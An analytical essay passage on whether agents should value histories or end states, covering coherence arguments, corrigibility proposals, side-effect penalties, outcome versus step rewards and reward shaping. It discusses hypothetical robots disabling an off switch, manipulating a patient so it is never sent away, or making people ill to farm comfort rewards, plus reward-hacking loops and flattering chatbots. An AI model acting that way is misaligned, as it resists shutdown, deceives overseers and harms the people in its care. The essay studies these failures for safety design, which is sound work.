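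Under further conditions, the memory that such preferences add to the state divides into *beliefs*, which affect what the person expects and how they judge risks, and *tastes*, which affect how much they value things now and how they weigh the present against the future. After a painful procedure, a patient may expect the next one to hurt more, and she may also value a quiet evening more than before. A doctor can correct the expectation by showing her that the next procedure is painless, but she may still value the quiet evening more. In some of Haskell's models, the same memory affects both beliefs and tastes, and the two can't be separated.

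Valuing a dying patient's comfort doesn't require any of these more complicated rules. A transient good requires a utility functional that depends on the history, but that functional can be a plain sum, as it was for her ten days. Rejecting the sum requires a further judgement about how the days affect one another's value, such as a preference for "both or neither" in the coin-flip test. People can agree that the nurse should go in without agreeing on that judgement.

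## Does rational choice require caring only about end states?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives no reason to care only about end states, but *coherence arguments* seem to offer one. They aim to show that someone whose choices don't fit any consistent set of preferences will sometimes give up something they want for nothing. In the standard example, a man pays to go round in a circle, and the objection is that he ends up where he began with less money. Similarly, when a nurse visits a patient who was alone, the patient is alone again afterwards and the nurse has used up an afternoon.

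### The pizza example

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, explains the idea with pizza. A customer prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts a free switch to onion, and another from onion to mushroom. He ends up with the mushroom slice he was going to get originally, and he has a penny less.

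No score for the slices could match his choices, because it would have to satisfy

$$u(\text{onion}) > u(\text{pineapple}) > u(\text{mushroom}) > u(\text{onion})$$

Yudkowsky calls the customer's behaviour a *dominated strategy*, meaning that some other strategy does strictly better. The customer could have kept the first slice and the penny. Any consistent ranking of the toppings would have prevented the loss, and the argument doesn't favour one ranking over another. Yudkowsky suggests that readers who doubt that a penny matters think of it as the time the customer spent moving slices around.

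Byrnes pointed out in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* that this argument assumes the customer cares which pizza he ends up eating. Suppose he has no preference about pizza but loves making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. If each of the three swaps gives him entertainment worth $j$ pence, he gains $3j - 1$ pence overall from a full circle. This is positive whenever a swap is worth more than a third of a penny to him, so the circle is wasteful only if he gets little or no enjoyment from the swaps.

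From outside, many ordinary purchases look like exploitation because the buyer pays to end up where she started. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of an airline that boasts of having exploited a passenger, who isn't worried. A holidaymaker who flies out and back has paid to end up back home, but she would have been exploited only if the holiday were worthless to her. Similarly, a nurse who sits with a patient for three hours leaves the ward as it was and has three hours less for other work. If only the state of things that evening counted, she would do better to stay in the office.

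The two kinds of customer behave alike, but we can tell them apart by describing the whole circle of trades to them in advance. A customer who cares only about what he eats will refuse to pay a penny to end up with the slice he already has, but one who enjoys the waiter's trips will pay it.

Someone who values histories can still have genuinely inconsistent preferences. Suppose a daughter is arranging her father's Sunday afternoon, and she prefers singing to a concert, a concert to the garden, and the garden to singing. She pays £5 to change the booking from the garden to the concert, then changes it for free to singing and back to the garden. Her father's afternoon is now the same as first planned, and she has wasted £5 unless she enjoys changing bookings. Coherence arguments therefore support having consistent preferences about whatever a person cares about, including how an afternoon is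 spent.

### When the feeling of certainty counts

Yudkowsky also discusses a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais, in which a passing experience may explain people's choices. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. But most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a coin toss added beforehand, where you get nothing on heads and play on tails. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition requires the same choice in both cases.

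Yudkowsky turns this pattern into a loss by imagining a switch set to A, the certain million. Before the coin toss, you pay a penny to move it to B, the 90% chance of $5 million. The coin lands tails, and you now prefer certainty, so you pay another penny to move the switch back to A, leaving you two pennies poorer than if you had never touched it.

Someone might reply that they value the feeling of being certain. Yudkowsky thinks this doesn't fit the expected-utility formalism, because probabilities would then produce utilities of their own. He also doubts that it is wise to give up a chance of millions for a minute's comfort. But he adds that valuing the emotions we feel while deciding isn't "mathematically improper".

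In a simple version, the feeling fits if we score histories. Suppose $1 million is worth 100 to someone, $5 million is worth 112, getting nothing is worth 0, and a minute of knowing that the million is safe is worth 2. A minute passes between the coin toss and the payout, but in the one-step gambles everything happens at once.

| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| A certain million, or a 90% chance of $5 million | 100 + 2 = 102 | 0.9 × 112 = 100.8 |
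| The same with the odds halved, in one step | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.45 × 112 = 50.4 |
| The switch, before the coin toss | 0.5 × 102 = 51 | 0.5 × 100.8 = 50.4 |

She makes both of the common choices, yet she leaves the switch at A and loses nothing, because she foresees a calm minute if the coin lands tails. She values that minute a sixth as much as the extra $4 million. Yudkowsky could reasonably ask whether that value is sensible, but he would be disagreeing about what matters, not proving that her choices are inconsistent.

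### The objection that history-based objectives forbid nothing

If enjoying the trip can excuse the pizza customer, a similar excuse seems to be available for any behaviour. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, makes this precise. For any policy, we can define a utility functional that gives the agent 1 at each step if it does what the policy would do after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. Over ten steps, an agent that follows the policy scores 10, and an agent that departs from it scores less. So every possible behaviour maximises some utility functional.

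The construction needs a small change if the agent can affect how long the history lasts. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off at step three. Following the policy would score 3, but the robot could score more by staying on at step three, losing one point, and then following the policy for many more steps. Giving the robot 0 for every step after its first departure from the policy removes this advantage.

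Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. Nobody can exploit the twitching robot, because it has nothing it would regret losing. On the ward, such a robot could twitch beside a suffering patient for ten hours and score perfectly under its functional.

Shah was replying to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent system must pursue goals. He agreed that nobody would build an intelligent machine that only twitched, but he noted that this is a fact about the builders and doesn't follow from the theorem. He also thought that utilities over snapshots of the world "can't capture everything we're interested in".

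His construction leads to the main objection to history-based objectives. If every behaviour maximises some utility functional, then saying that an agent maximises one neither explains what it does nor rules out any behaviour. A nurse who ignores a patient could claim to value histories in which nurses ignore patients, and a theory that allows any such claim gives no guidance.

The objection is correct about utility functionals in general, but it also applies to end-state utilities if the state includes enough detail. If the final state includes a running total of Shah's points, an end-state utility that depends on this total will also justify any behaviour. Under reversible laws, including the exact microstate of the world would have the same effect as the running total. The pizza argument has force because it describes the end with only two facts, the slice and the money. An objective gets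 its content from a limit on which differences may count, and we can impose such a limit on histories as easily as on end states.

### Limits that give an objective content

Suppose we require a nurse's objective to have the form

$$U = c \times (\text{comfortable days}) + v \times (\text{doses left over})$$

where $c$ and $v$ are positive. This is a utility functional, because it counts days that leave no trace. On Monday the nurse could make a patient comfortable with one dose, but keeps it. On Tuesday the nurse uses two doses to make a similar patient comfortable for a day. Monday's choice makes sense only if $v \ge c$, and Tuesday's only if $c \ge 2v$. Together they imply $v \ge 2v$, which is impossible.

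The nurse also wasted a dose, since treating Monday's patient instead of Tuesday's would have produced the same number of comfortable days and left one more dose in the cabinet. So a strategy can be dominated even when the objective counts passing experiences.

Yudkowsky uses similar reasoning about a hospital administrator called Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives he saves. Robert has to act as if each life has a consistent price in dollars, apart from complications with purchases too large for his remaining budget. Otherwise, he could save more lives by moving the same money around. The argument would still work if we replaced "lives saved" with "comfortable days".

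One possible limit is to allow only functionals with short descriptions. Specifying an arbitrary functional takes a separate number for every history, while specifying a sum of rewards for each step takes far fewer. Most random policies have no short description, so this limit excludes most of the functionals that would justify them. Shah suggested that a utility function an AI system explicitly represents would have to be fairly simple, and that simple ones seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour.

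Simplicity is not enough by itself, because "one point for each twitch" is simpler than any account of comfort. We also have to limit what the functional can depend on. If it can depend only on what people experience, it can't justify the robot's twitches, which do nothing for the patient. The nurse also can't justify ignoring the patient by appealing to the value of ignoring people.

This limit excludes some values that many people hold. Someone who objects to a patient getting the window bed through bribery, even if nobody's comfort changes, needs a functional that also covers how people act. A designer could include experiences, promises and fair procedures but not twitches. Consistency alone doesn't determine where to draw the line, just as it doesn't determine whether onions taste better than mushrooms.

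We can also ask what an agent would do in other circumstances. A robot that planned to twitch as often as possible would recharge its battery before it ran out. Shah's robot would keep twitching until its battery ran out. The two behave the same way until their batteries run low, but only the first pursues a goal. So we can't conclude that an agent is trying to maximise a utility functional just because its behaviour fits it.

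### Pressure towards consistency

Some of Shah's readers thought he had made the theorem seem less relevant than it is. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), by Ronny Fernandez, calls Shah's argument technically sound but suggests that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace also argues against Shah, because she thinks coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, though not a guarantee of it. By "goal-directed" she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

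Training is one plausible source of such a force. If developers grade agents by how much money they have at the end of a trading day, agents that pay to go in circles will get low grades. Training will then tend to remove that habit, whether or not the agents accept an argument about rationality.

But the pressure depends on what the developers grade. If they graded a care robot by the patient's comfort in every hour, training would favour robots that use medicine for comfort, even when it has no lasting benefit. Training on final results favours agents that pursue final results because the developers chose to measure those. This doesn't show that an agent is mistaken to value the hours in between.

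### Where Byrnes draws the line

Byrnes took Shah's point as a reason to build AI systems with more than one kind of preference. He separates preferences about the world after a course of action from all other preferences, which is close to separating end states from histories but not the same. In a later comment, he said that someone who cares what the universe is like in both 3000 AD and 4000 AD still has preferences purely about future states. But scoring the universe at both dates means scoring two checkpoints, which an end-state utility can't do in general.

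Suppose a patient will die in two weeks, and we score the ward a month from now.

| What someone values | A preference about future states, in Byrnes's sense? | Can an end-state utility express it? |
|---|---|---|
| A remade bed next month | Yes | Yes |
| The patient's comfort next week, from a music player that a nurse sets up today | Yes | No |
| The patient's comfort during today's visit | No | No |

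Byrnes's distinction concerns whether an agent cares about what happens while it acts, whereas irreducibility concerns whether anything that matters is missing from the last state, regardless of who was acting when it happened. The comfort the music player brings comes after the nurse's action, so an agent with preferences only about future states, in Byrnes's sense, could still care about it. But the comfort is a transient good that ends before the score is taken, so a score of the last state alone would miss it.

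One reader of *Consequentialism & corrigibility* counted everything in a history as a consequence. That is an objection to Byrnes's wording, but his distinction between valuing end states and valuing histories still holds. Even if we call the patient's comfort a consequence, it is not part of the state the ward will be in next month.

### What did Yudkowsky claim?

In 2021, Byrnes had the impression that Yudkowsky expected powerful AI systems to have preferences only about future states. Readers challenged this in 2025, in comments on a later Byrnes essay about why he thought advanced AI would be hard to align with human aims.

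One reader argued that Yudkowsky usually makes clear what the agent in each example cares about, and has never claimed that rational agents can care only about the distant future. Another thought Yudkowsky meant utilities over whole worlds, including how they unfold. Byrnes replied that he had attributed the view to Yudkowsky only as "a strong default". He remained unconvinced, but added a caveat to his essay and said he no longer wanted to argue about what Yudkowsky believed.

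*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* supports the view that a rational agent can care about more than end states. Yudkowsky says the argument needs to suppose that Robert cares only about lives, and he grants that people may also value how they feel while deciding. When he explains that utility has no natural unit, he suggests measuring everything against a very short-lived good, the joy of watching a cat chase a laser pointer for ten seconds.

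Byrnes is right about the pizza example, however. In a footnote, Yudkowsky says he assumes the customer prefers more money to less, but he doesn't say he also assumes the swaps have no value of their own. Most readers would take the second assumption for granted, and the example fails without it. The essay therefore doesn't require rational agents to care only about end states. It can't settle what Yudkowsky expects future AI systems to want, which is a separate question.

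### Counting how things go as well as how they end

Byrnes was mainly interested in *corrigible* AI, meaning AI that lets people switch it off or change its goals. A corrigible system doesn't disable its off switch, repairs the switch if it breaks, and doesn't try to get people to press it.

*Consequentialism & corrigibility* sketches a system that scores each possible plan on how well it fits each of two ideas. The first is that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips, which stand for any final result. The second is that humans will remain in control. The system combines the two scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and chooses the plan with the best combined score. This resembles a Bolza objective, because one part concerns the end state and the other concerns the path to it.

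Suppose a plan to take over a factory and return it later scores 10 for paperclips and 2 for human control, while a plan to ask the owners first scores 6 and 9. If paperclips have weight $\alpha$, the plans are worth

$$10\alpha + 2(1-\alpha) = 2 + 8\alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad 6\alpha + 9(1-\alpha) = 9 - 3\alpha$$

If $\alpha$ is below about 0.64, the system asks first. Adding a term for human control therefore helps only if the term has enough weight given the available plans, and the system could still choose a plan expected to produce far more paperclips. Byrnes left open whether to use an average or a more complicated rule.

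Byrnes thought an AI system could learn the idea of humans remaining in control much as people learn other ideas that extend over time, such as going to a football game. What would happen in strange situations where the idea breaks down was, he said, an important, hard and open question. In the comments, a reader argued that a system that makes effective plans would find ways to fool whatever part of it judges whether humans are in control. Byrnes replied that a system that really wanted humans in control, as it understood the idea, would not want to fool itself, though he granted that its understanding might still differ from ours in unusual cases. By 2025 he had become somewhat more sceptical of this line of research.

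### What would have happened

Another reader of *Consequentialism & corrigibility* argued that even a whole history leaves out something people want. When we want to be able to turn off an AI system, we care about what it would do if we tried, even if we never try.

Byrnes suggested that it might be enough to rank histories. In his ranking, the best history is one in which he doesn't press the off switch, the next best is one in which he presses it and the AI turns off, and the worst is one in which he presses it and the AI stays on. The reader answered that an AI with this ranking has a reason to influence whether he presses the switch.

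Suppose a robot on the ward scores 3 if the patient never sends it away, 2 if she sends it away and it leaves, and 0 if she sends it away and it stays. It can secure the 3 by persuading her that no one else will come. This doesn't lower its score, because in the resulting history she never sends the robot away.

A functional can do better if the description of each moment includes whether the patient could send the robot away. It could then give a point for every hour in which the robot would leave if she asked and has not manipulated her decision. The state now includes facts about what would happen, just as it could include whether a patient's bell works when she isn't ringing it. But someone has to define manipulation and determine what the robot would have done. The reader concluded that human control calls for preferences about counterfactuals, which a record of actual events can't express.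 Byrnes said the concept he had in mind for his own proposal also involved causes and counterfactuals.

### Preferences only between histories of equal length

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, has proposed dropping a different assumption, the completeness condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. He suggests training AI agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, measured by the time until someone shuts the agent down. The agent can prefer one five-hour history to another, but it has no preference between a five-hour history and an eight-hour one.

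An agent can lack a preference between two histories without being indifferent between them. Suppose a care robot prefers a five-hour history in which the patient is comfortable for four hours to one in which the patient is comfortable for three. If it were indifferent between each of these and an eight-hour history with five comfortable hours, transitivity would make it indifferent between the two five-hour histories, which contradicts its preference. So if the robot has no preference between the eight-hour history and either five-hour one, its preferences can't be represented by assigning a single number to each history, and Thornley's agents have no utility functional over all histories.

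The proposal is meant to remove an agent's reason to prevent its own shutdown. Suppose the robot is equally likely to run for five hours or eight, and the patient would be comfortable for four hours in the first case and seven in the second. The robot could spend an hour disabling its off switch. The patient would then have one less comfortable hour in either case, but the robot's chance of running for eight hours would rise to 90%.

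| | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable hours if it runs for five hours | 4 | 3 |
| Comfortable hours if it runs for eight hours | 7 | 6 |
| Expected comfortable hours | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5 | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.7 |

A robot that maximises expected comfort disables the switch. Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, the kind of agent he describes would choose as if it ignored the probabilities of different lengths. It would compare four hours with three and seven with six, so it would leave the switch alone. This argument requires that disabling the switch reduce the hours of comfort, because otherwise both comparisons would be ties.

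The robot also gives no weight to comfort that the patient gains only because the robot runs longer. Its designers may accept this, since they want people to decide how long it runs. But the robot's objective would be an incomplete account of what is good for the patient, because three more comfortable hours are better for her.

Coherence arguments seem to pose a problem for agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose the robot has a five-hour assignment with four comfortable hours. It has no preference between this and the eight-hour assignment with five comfortable hours, so it may accept a swap. For the same reason, it may then swap the eight-hour assignment for a five-hour one with three comfortable hours, which it ranks below the assignment it started with.

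The robot can avoid this loss by refusing any option it ranks below one it has already turned down. It would then reject the last swap, although a robot that had started with the eight-hour assignment could accept it. An agent can therefore avoid this kind of loss without ranking every pair of histories, as long as it remembers which options it has given up.

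## What goes wrong when an AI agent is scored on the end alone, or on passing moments?

Coherence arguments leave designers free to choose what an agent's objective counts, and designers can choose badly. An agent scored only on the end state is indifferent to suffering that leaves no trace, while one scored on passing moments can have a reason to bring about the bad situations in which those moments occur.

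### Penalties for side effects

A robot that earns its reward for carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because the reward covers only the box. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried to prevent such damage without listing everything that a robot shouldn't break. They subtract a penalty at each step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

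Here $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop everyone else from changing anything. In a simulated sushi restaurant, robots with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is the state that would exist had the robot never acted, a robot can rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, earn its reward, and then put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each state with the one that would have followed if the robot had done nothing on its last step. They also project both states forward to catch delayed damage.

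To measure departures from the baseline, they use *reachability*. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, written $R(x;y)$, is the highest expected value of $\gamma_r^N$ that any policy achieves, where $N$ is the number of steps it takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

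Once the vase is broken, the agent can no longer reach any state with an intact vase, so the penalty is large. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the penalty applies only to irreversible changes.

This measure can penalize hurting a patient no more than helping her. Suppose a patient on a ward can be calm, in pain or listening to a story, and the robot can move her from any of these states to any other in one step. She is calm and would stay calm if the robot did nothing. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the robot gets no penalty for hurting her, because it could always make her calm again. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, hurting her lowers the reachability of the calm state from 1 to 0.9 and makes no other state harder to reach, so the penalty is $0.1/3$, or about 0.033. The robot gets the same penalty for reading to her, or for relieving pain that would otherwise continue.

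*Attainable utility*, a measure developed by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner and his colleagues, tracks changes in how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals. If the patient's comfort is one of those goals, the penalty does reflect her pain. But the version that Krakovna and colleagues describe penalises gains as well as losses, so it penalises the robot as much for relieving a patient as for hurting her.

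A later paper by the same group explains why these measures are insensitive to pain. According to Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else in the same environment afterwards. They therefore reward an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In a deterministic world, the reward for a future task is

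$$\gamma^{\max(n, n')}$$

where $n$ is the number of steps the task would take from the actual state, and $n'$ the number it would take if the agent had done nothing so far. The agent gets full credit if it leaves every task at least as close as doing nothing would have.

A dying patient's pain makes no future task harder. After she dies, $n$ is the same for every task whether she spent her last ten days in comfort or in distress. Doing nothing is also the baseline, so the agent loses no credit for neglecting her. Krakovna and colleagues argue that bad outcomes that happen by default are not an agent's side effects, because the agent doesn't cause them. That is sensible for a robot that carries boxes, but a care robot's worst failures may well be failures to act.

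These methods aim to prevent damage to the environment, and in small test worlds they do this better than simpler penalties. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues wrote that avoiding the bad behaviours in their tests was a "bare minimum". The methods are difficult to apply to more capable agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out that they require states the designer can observe, while advanced agents may work in settings that nobody can observe fully. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites the reachability penalty as earlier work on unwanted effects.

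*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes these measures for protecting the agent's own future options, and the criticism also applies on the ward. The paper instead applies similar reasoning to harm to the person in the agent's care. It also describes work by Saisubramanian and colleagues in which an agent learns a penalty for side effects from people's feedback. Either approach could count an hour of pain that leaves no trace, provided that the definition of harm includes it or the people giving feedback see it and object.

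### Rewards for the final result

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, often train them with an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. According to two surveys, *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) and *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), they do this because a program can check a mathematical answer easily and reliably, whereas judging each step of the reasoning takes a lot of work and is subjective. The second survey adds that interest grew after the success of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained in this way. One known drawback is that a model may earn the full reward for a faulty argument that happens to reach the right answer, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes.

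An agent that telephones people or runs commands on a computer affects the world at every step, whereas the unscored steps in a mathematics problem are only text. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) consider an agent that settles a billing dispute for a customer. It might ring someone who has asked not to be contacted, or call outside business hours. These calls don't change how the dispute ends, and may even end it sooner, so the reward for settling it doesn't discourage them. The annoyance of someone interrupted in the evening is a passing harm, like the patient's pain but much milder.

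In the training method that Li and Shi discuss, a model attempts the same task several times, and the training program strengthens the behaviour in attempts that scored above the group's average. Suppose four attempts all settle the dispute, but in the fourth the agent makes nine unwanted calls. If only the outcome is scored, each attempt gets 1, so none is above or below average and the model learns nothing from them. If each unwanted call lowers the score by 0.1, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, with an average of 0.775, and the program discourages the behaviour in the fourth attempt.

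Li and Shi tested such penalties with rules that a program could check, such as not repeating a request that someone had just refused. In simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks, models trained on outcomes alone learned to finish the job but broke a rule in nearly every attempt. Adding the penalties brought violations close to zero without lowering the success rate. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which an agent issues real commands to a computer, the penalties reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt.

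The TerminalBench result is weak evidence about capable agents, because the model was small and completed only about a tenth of the tasks under either method. Li also works for Pine AI, which has a commercial interest in such agents. Still, the experiment shows that rewarding results can leave a harmful habit in place and that scoring the path can reduce it.

The penalties must be combined with a reward for finishing the task. When Li and Shi removed that reward, success fell to zero in every run, because doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid a penalty. One of their design rules is therefore to penalise bad actions and never a lack of progress. A robot trained on such penalties would learn not to hurt a patient but would have no reason to sit with her. Li and Shi also give credit when the agent meets an obligation, such as checking something before it acts. On a ward, the robot could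 get credit each time a patient asks for company and it comes.

### Scoring the transition

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, make a broader proposal to change what the utility function depends on. They start from cases in which a powerful AI system satisfies a goal in a way that horrifies the people who set it. A system meant to make everyone flourish could kill everyone, since nobody would then be failing to flourish. Or it could secretly kill most people and leave a few who are doing well and don't know about the killings. Aliman and Kester think such cases arise partly because the utility function depends only on the result.

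In a companion paper, *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), they replace the utility of an outcome, $U(s')$, with

$$U_x(s, a, s')$$

which scores the whole transition from state $s$ through action $a$ to state $s'$, as judged by a particular person $x$. The psychological evidence they cite suggests that people judge an act by who does it and whom it harms as well as by what it leads to. Their function can give a low score to killing everyone even if the state afterwards meets the stated goal.

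On the ward, scoring transitions works if the steps are short. If one step covers all ten days, a drug might work for one patient and fail for another, yet both histories would have the same start, action and end. $U_x$ would then give them the same score. Daily steps solve this problem, but the designer needs a rule for combining the daily scores, and a simple sum ignores their order, as Velleman's two lives show.

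Finding the numbers is the larger difficulty. Aliman and Kester suggest that people could watch films or virtual-reality simulations of possible transitions and rate them. They acknowledge that doing this directly would not scale and that nobody could rate every possible future. As an approximation, each person would choose weights for a set of measurable factors, and society would add up the results and revise them regularly. They had not tested any of this and left experiments to later work.

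They also suggest measuring how pleasant viewers feel throughout a simulation and adding up the results. That would capture a passing experience, but the viewer's rather than the patient's. People might feel worse watching a nurse comfort a crying patient than watching an empty corridor while she cries alone behind a closed door. Scoring the transition allows the objective to count the patient's afternoon, but someone still has to judge that afternoon from her point of view.

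### When comfort pays and illness costs nothing

Suppose a designer gives a robot 3 points each time it comforts someone who is ill. A healthy person falls ill, the robot comforts her, and she recovers. The robot earns 3 points for this round, but it would earn nothing if she stayed in perfect health for a year. If the robot can make her ill again without anyone noticing, ten rounds earn it 30 points.

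The designer has counted a good moment, the comfort, but left out the illness that made it possible. If the illness also counts, at −5, a round in which the robot comforts someone who is ill is worth $-5 + 3 = -2$. The robot then does best to keep people healthy, since that is worth 0. If someone falls ill anyway, the robot still has a reason to comfort her, because comfort raises the value of the round from −5 to −2.

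The details of this penalty are easy to get wrong. If the robot loses the 5 points only when an illness begins, it can keep the patient ill and comfort her repeatedly. After it comforts her twice, its total is $-5 + 3 + 3 = 1$, so it again gains from her illness. The designer has to keep subtracting points for as long as the illness lasts.

Agents have exploited loops like this in practice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist earned rewards for moving closer to a goal. It was not penalized for moving away, so it learned to circle the goal at varying distances and never finished. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course kept circling through the same targets without completing the lap.

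### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Designers add such intermediate rewards, a practice called *reward shaping*, because an agent that earns a reward only at the goal may take very long to find it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to do this safely. They choose a potential $\Phi$ for each state and add to each step's reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

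For the cyclist, $\Phi$ could rise as the distance to the goal falls. Moving closer then earns a reward and moving away loses one.

With bounded potentials, these additions add up to the same total over every endless history from the same start, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may make a worse policy look best. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that did not come from a potential.

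With $\gamma = 1$, the additions around any closed loop sum to zero, as the zero-loop theorem requires. For example, suppose that on the ward health has a potential of 0, illness −5 and comforted illness −2. Falling ill then adds −5, comfort adds +3 and recovery adds +2. Recovery without comfort adds +5. The table compares this with the other ways of scoring a round.

| What happens in one round | Score for comfort only | Score for comfort and illness | Potential differences |
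|---|---|---|---|
| She stays healthy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She falls ill, gets comfort and recovers | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| She falls ill, gets no comfort and recovers | 0 | −5 | 0 |

Using potential differences as rewards protects her from a robot that would make people ill to collect more reward. But the property that prevents this exploitation also keeps the rewards from valuing a good that doesn't last, so, as with the nurse's visit, they give the robot no overall reason to comfort her.

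We can meet both aims, because an agent has a reason to start a loop only if the loop's total score is positive. In the middle column of scores, no loop has a positive total, yet a comforted illness is still worth 3 points more than an uncomforted one. Ng and colleagues' method is for rewards that help an agent pursue an objective, and these should cancel. The reward for comfort should remain, because the patient's comfort is part of the objective itself.

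Some loops should have a positive value. If the father with dementia enjoys an hour of singing and is no worse off afterwards, the loop from quiet to singing and back has a positive value, and it would be good for his daughter to come again tomorrow. A loop is dangerous when it is positive only because the score omits something, such as the illness or the effort of singing for six hours without a rest.

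The same result applies to language models. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) examines when rewards for intermediate steps lead a model to the same behaviour as a reward for the final outcome. Every action that maximises the total step reward must also maximise the outcome reward, and rewards based on a potential can ensure this. Such rewards could teach the telephone agent to settle disputes faster, but not to avoid interrupting people, because they preserve an objective that does not count the interruptions.

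### Means treated as ends

To keep helpful hints separate from the objective, a designer has to know which moments people value for themselves. Marklund and colleagues show how badly an agent can behave if its reward mixes the two even slightly. Their example has three states:

- The *common* state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step.
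- The *instrumental goal* has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The *terminal goal* has a large reward $M$, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The designer wants the highest average reward per step. Suppose $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. An agent does best by always trying to move, which earns 99 in each round of about 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. It does worst by staying at the instrumental goal forever, which earns −1 per step.

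The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high *value*, meaning the future reward that an agent can expect from there compared with the long-run average. In this example, its value is about 97 points higher than that of the common state, because 100 points are one step away. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function *conflates* reward and value if, apart from its zero point and unit, it has the form

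$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

for some $\beta$ greater than 0 and at most 1. With $\beta = 0.05$ and a score of 0 for the common state, the instrumental goal gets $0.95 \times (-1) + 0.05 \times 97$, or about 3.9. The terminal goal stays very close to 100.

| What the agent does | True reward per step | Conflated reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps going round | 0.97 | 1.02 |
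| Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 | 3.90 |

An agent that maximises the conflated reward therefore chooses the worst possible behaviour. With these numbers, this happens for any $\beta$ above about 0.02. Marklund and colleagues proved more generally that, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, the same happens if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

They identify two features that make an environment vulnerable. It has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and high-value states that the agent can easily visit often but whose reward is well below average. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real reward functions. The ward loop has a different fault. Comfort really is an end there, but the designer forgot to account for a downside.

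An AI system that learns a reward function from people's choices can treat a means as an end. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables or may want to be healthy. A common learning method assumes that people compare only the rewards within the two short histories they see. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, the method learns value, which includes expected future rewards, as if it were reward. Marklund and colleagues show that the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant when every comparison is between two single steps from the same state and the comparisons connect all the states.

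In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. Agents with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients are treated by resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods. A reward learned from professional sessions might give points for each short period of resistance, such as one minute. A cured patient stops coming to therapy and earns the system no more points, so the system might have the patient repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely, even though the exercise is unpleasant and worth doing only as a step towards a cure.

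A company that noticed this would fix it, but the system might then settle on some other intermediate step. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) discusses general precautions against a faulty reward, such as keeping an agent's behaviour close to that of an earlier version or stopping its training early. Both also limit the good the agent can do. Alternatively, people can keep revising the reward as they see what the agent does.

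### Comfort that has later costs

Even a moment that people value for itself can be a bad target if it has lasting effects. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of single responses. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that these ratings capture how a conversation feels at the time but miss how many such conversations affect a person. In their example, a flattering chatbot's reassurance comforts users but may weaken their ability to reflect on themselves, think critically and resolve conflicts.

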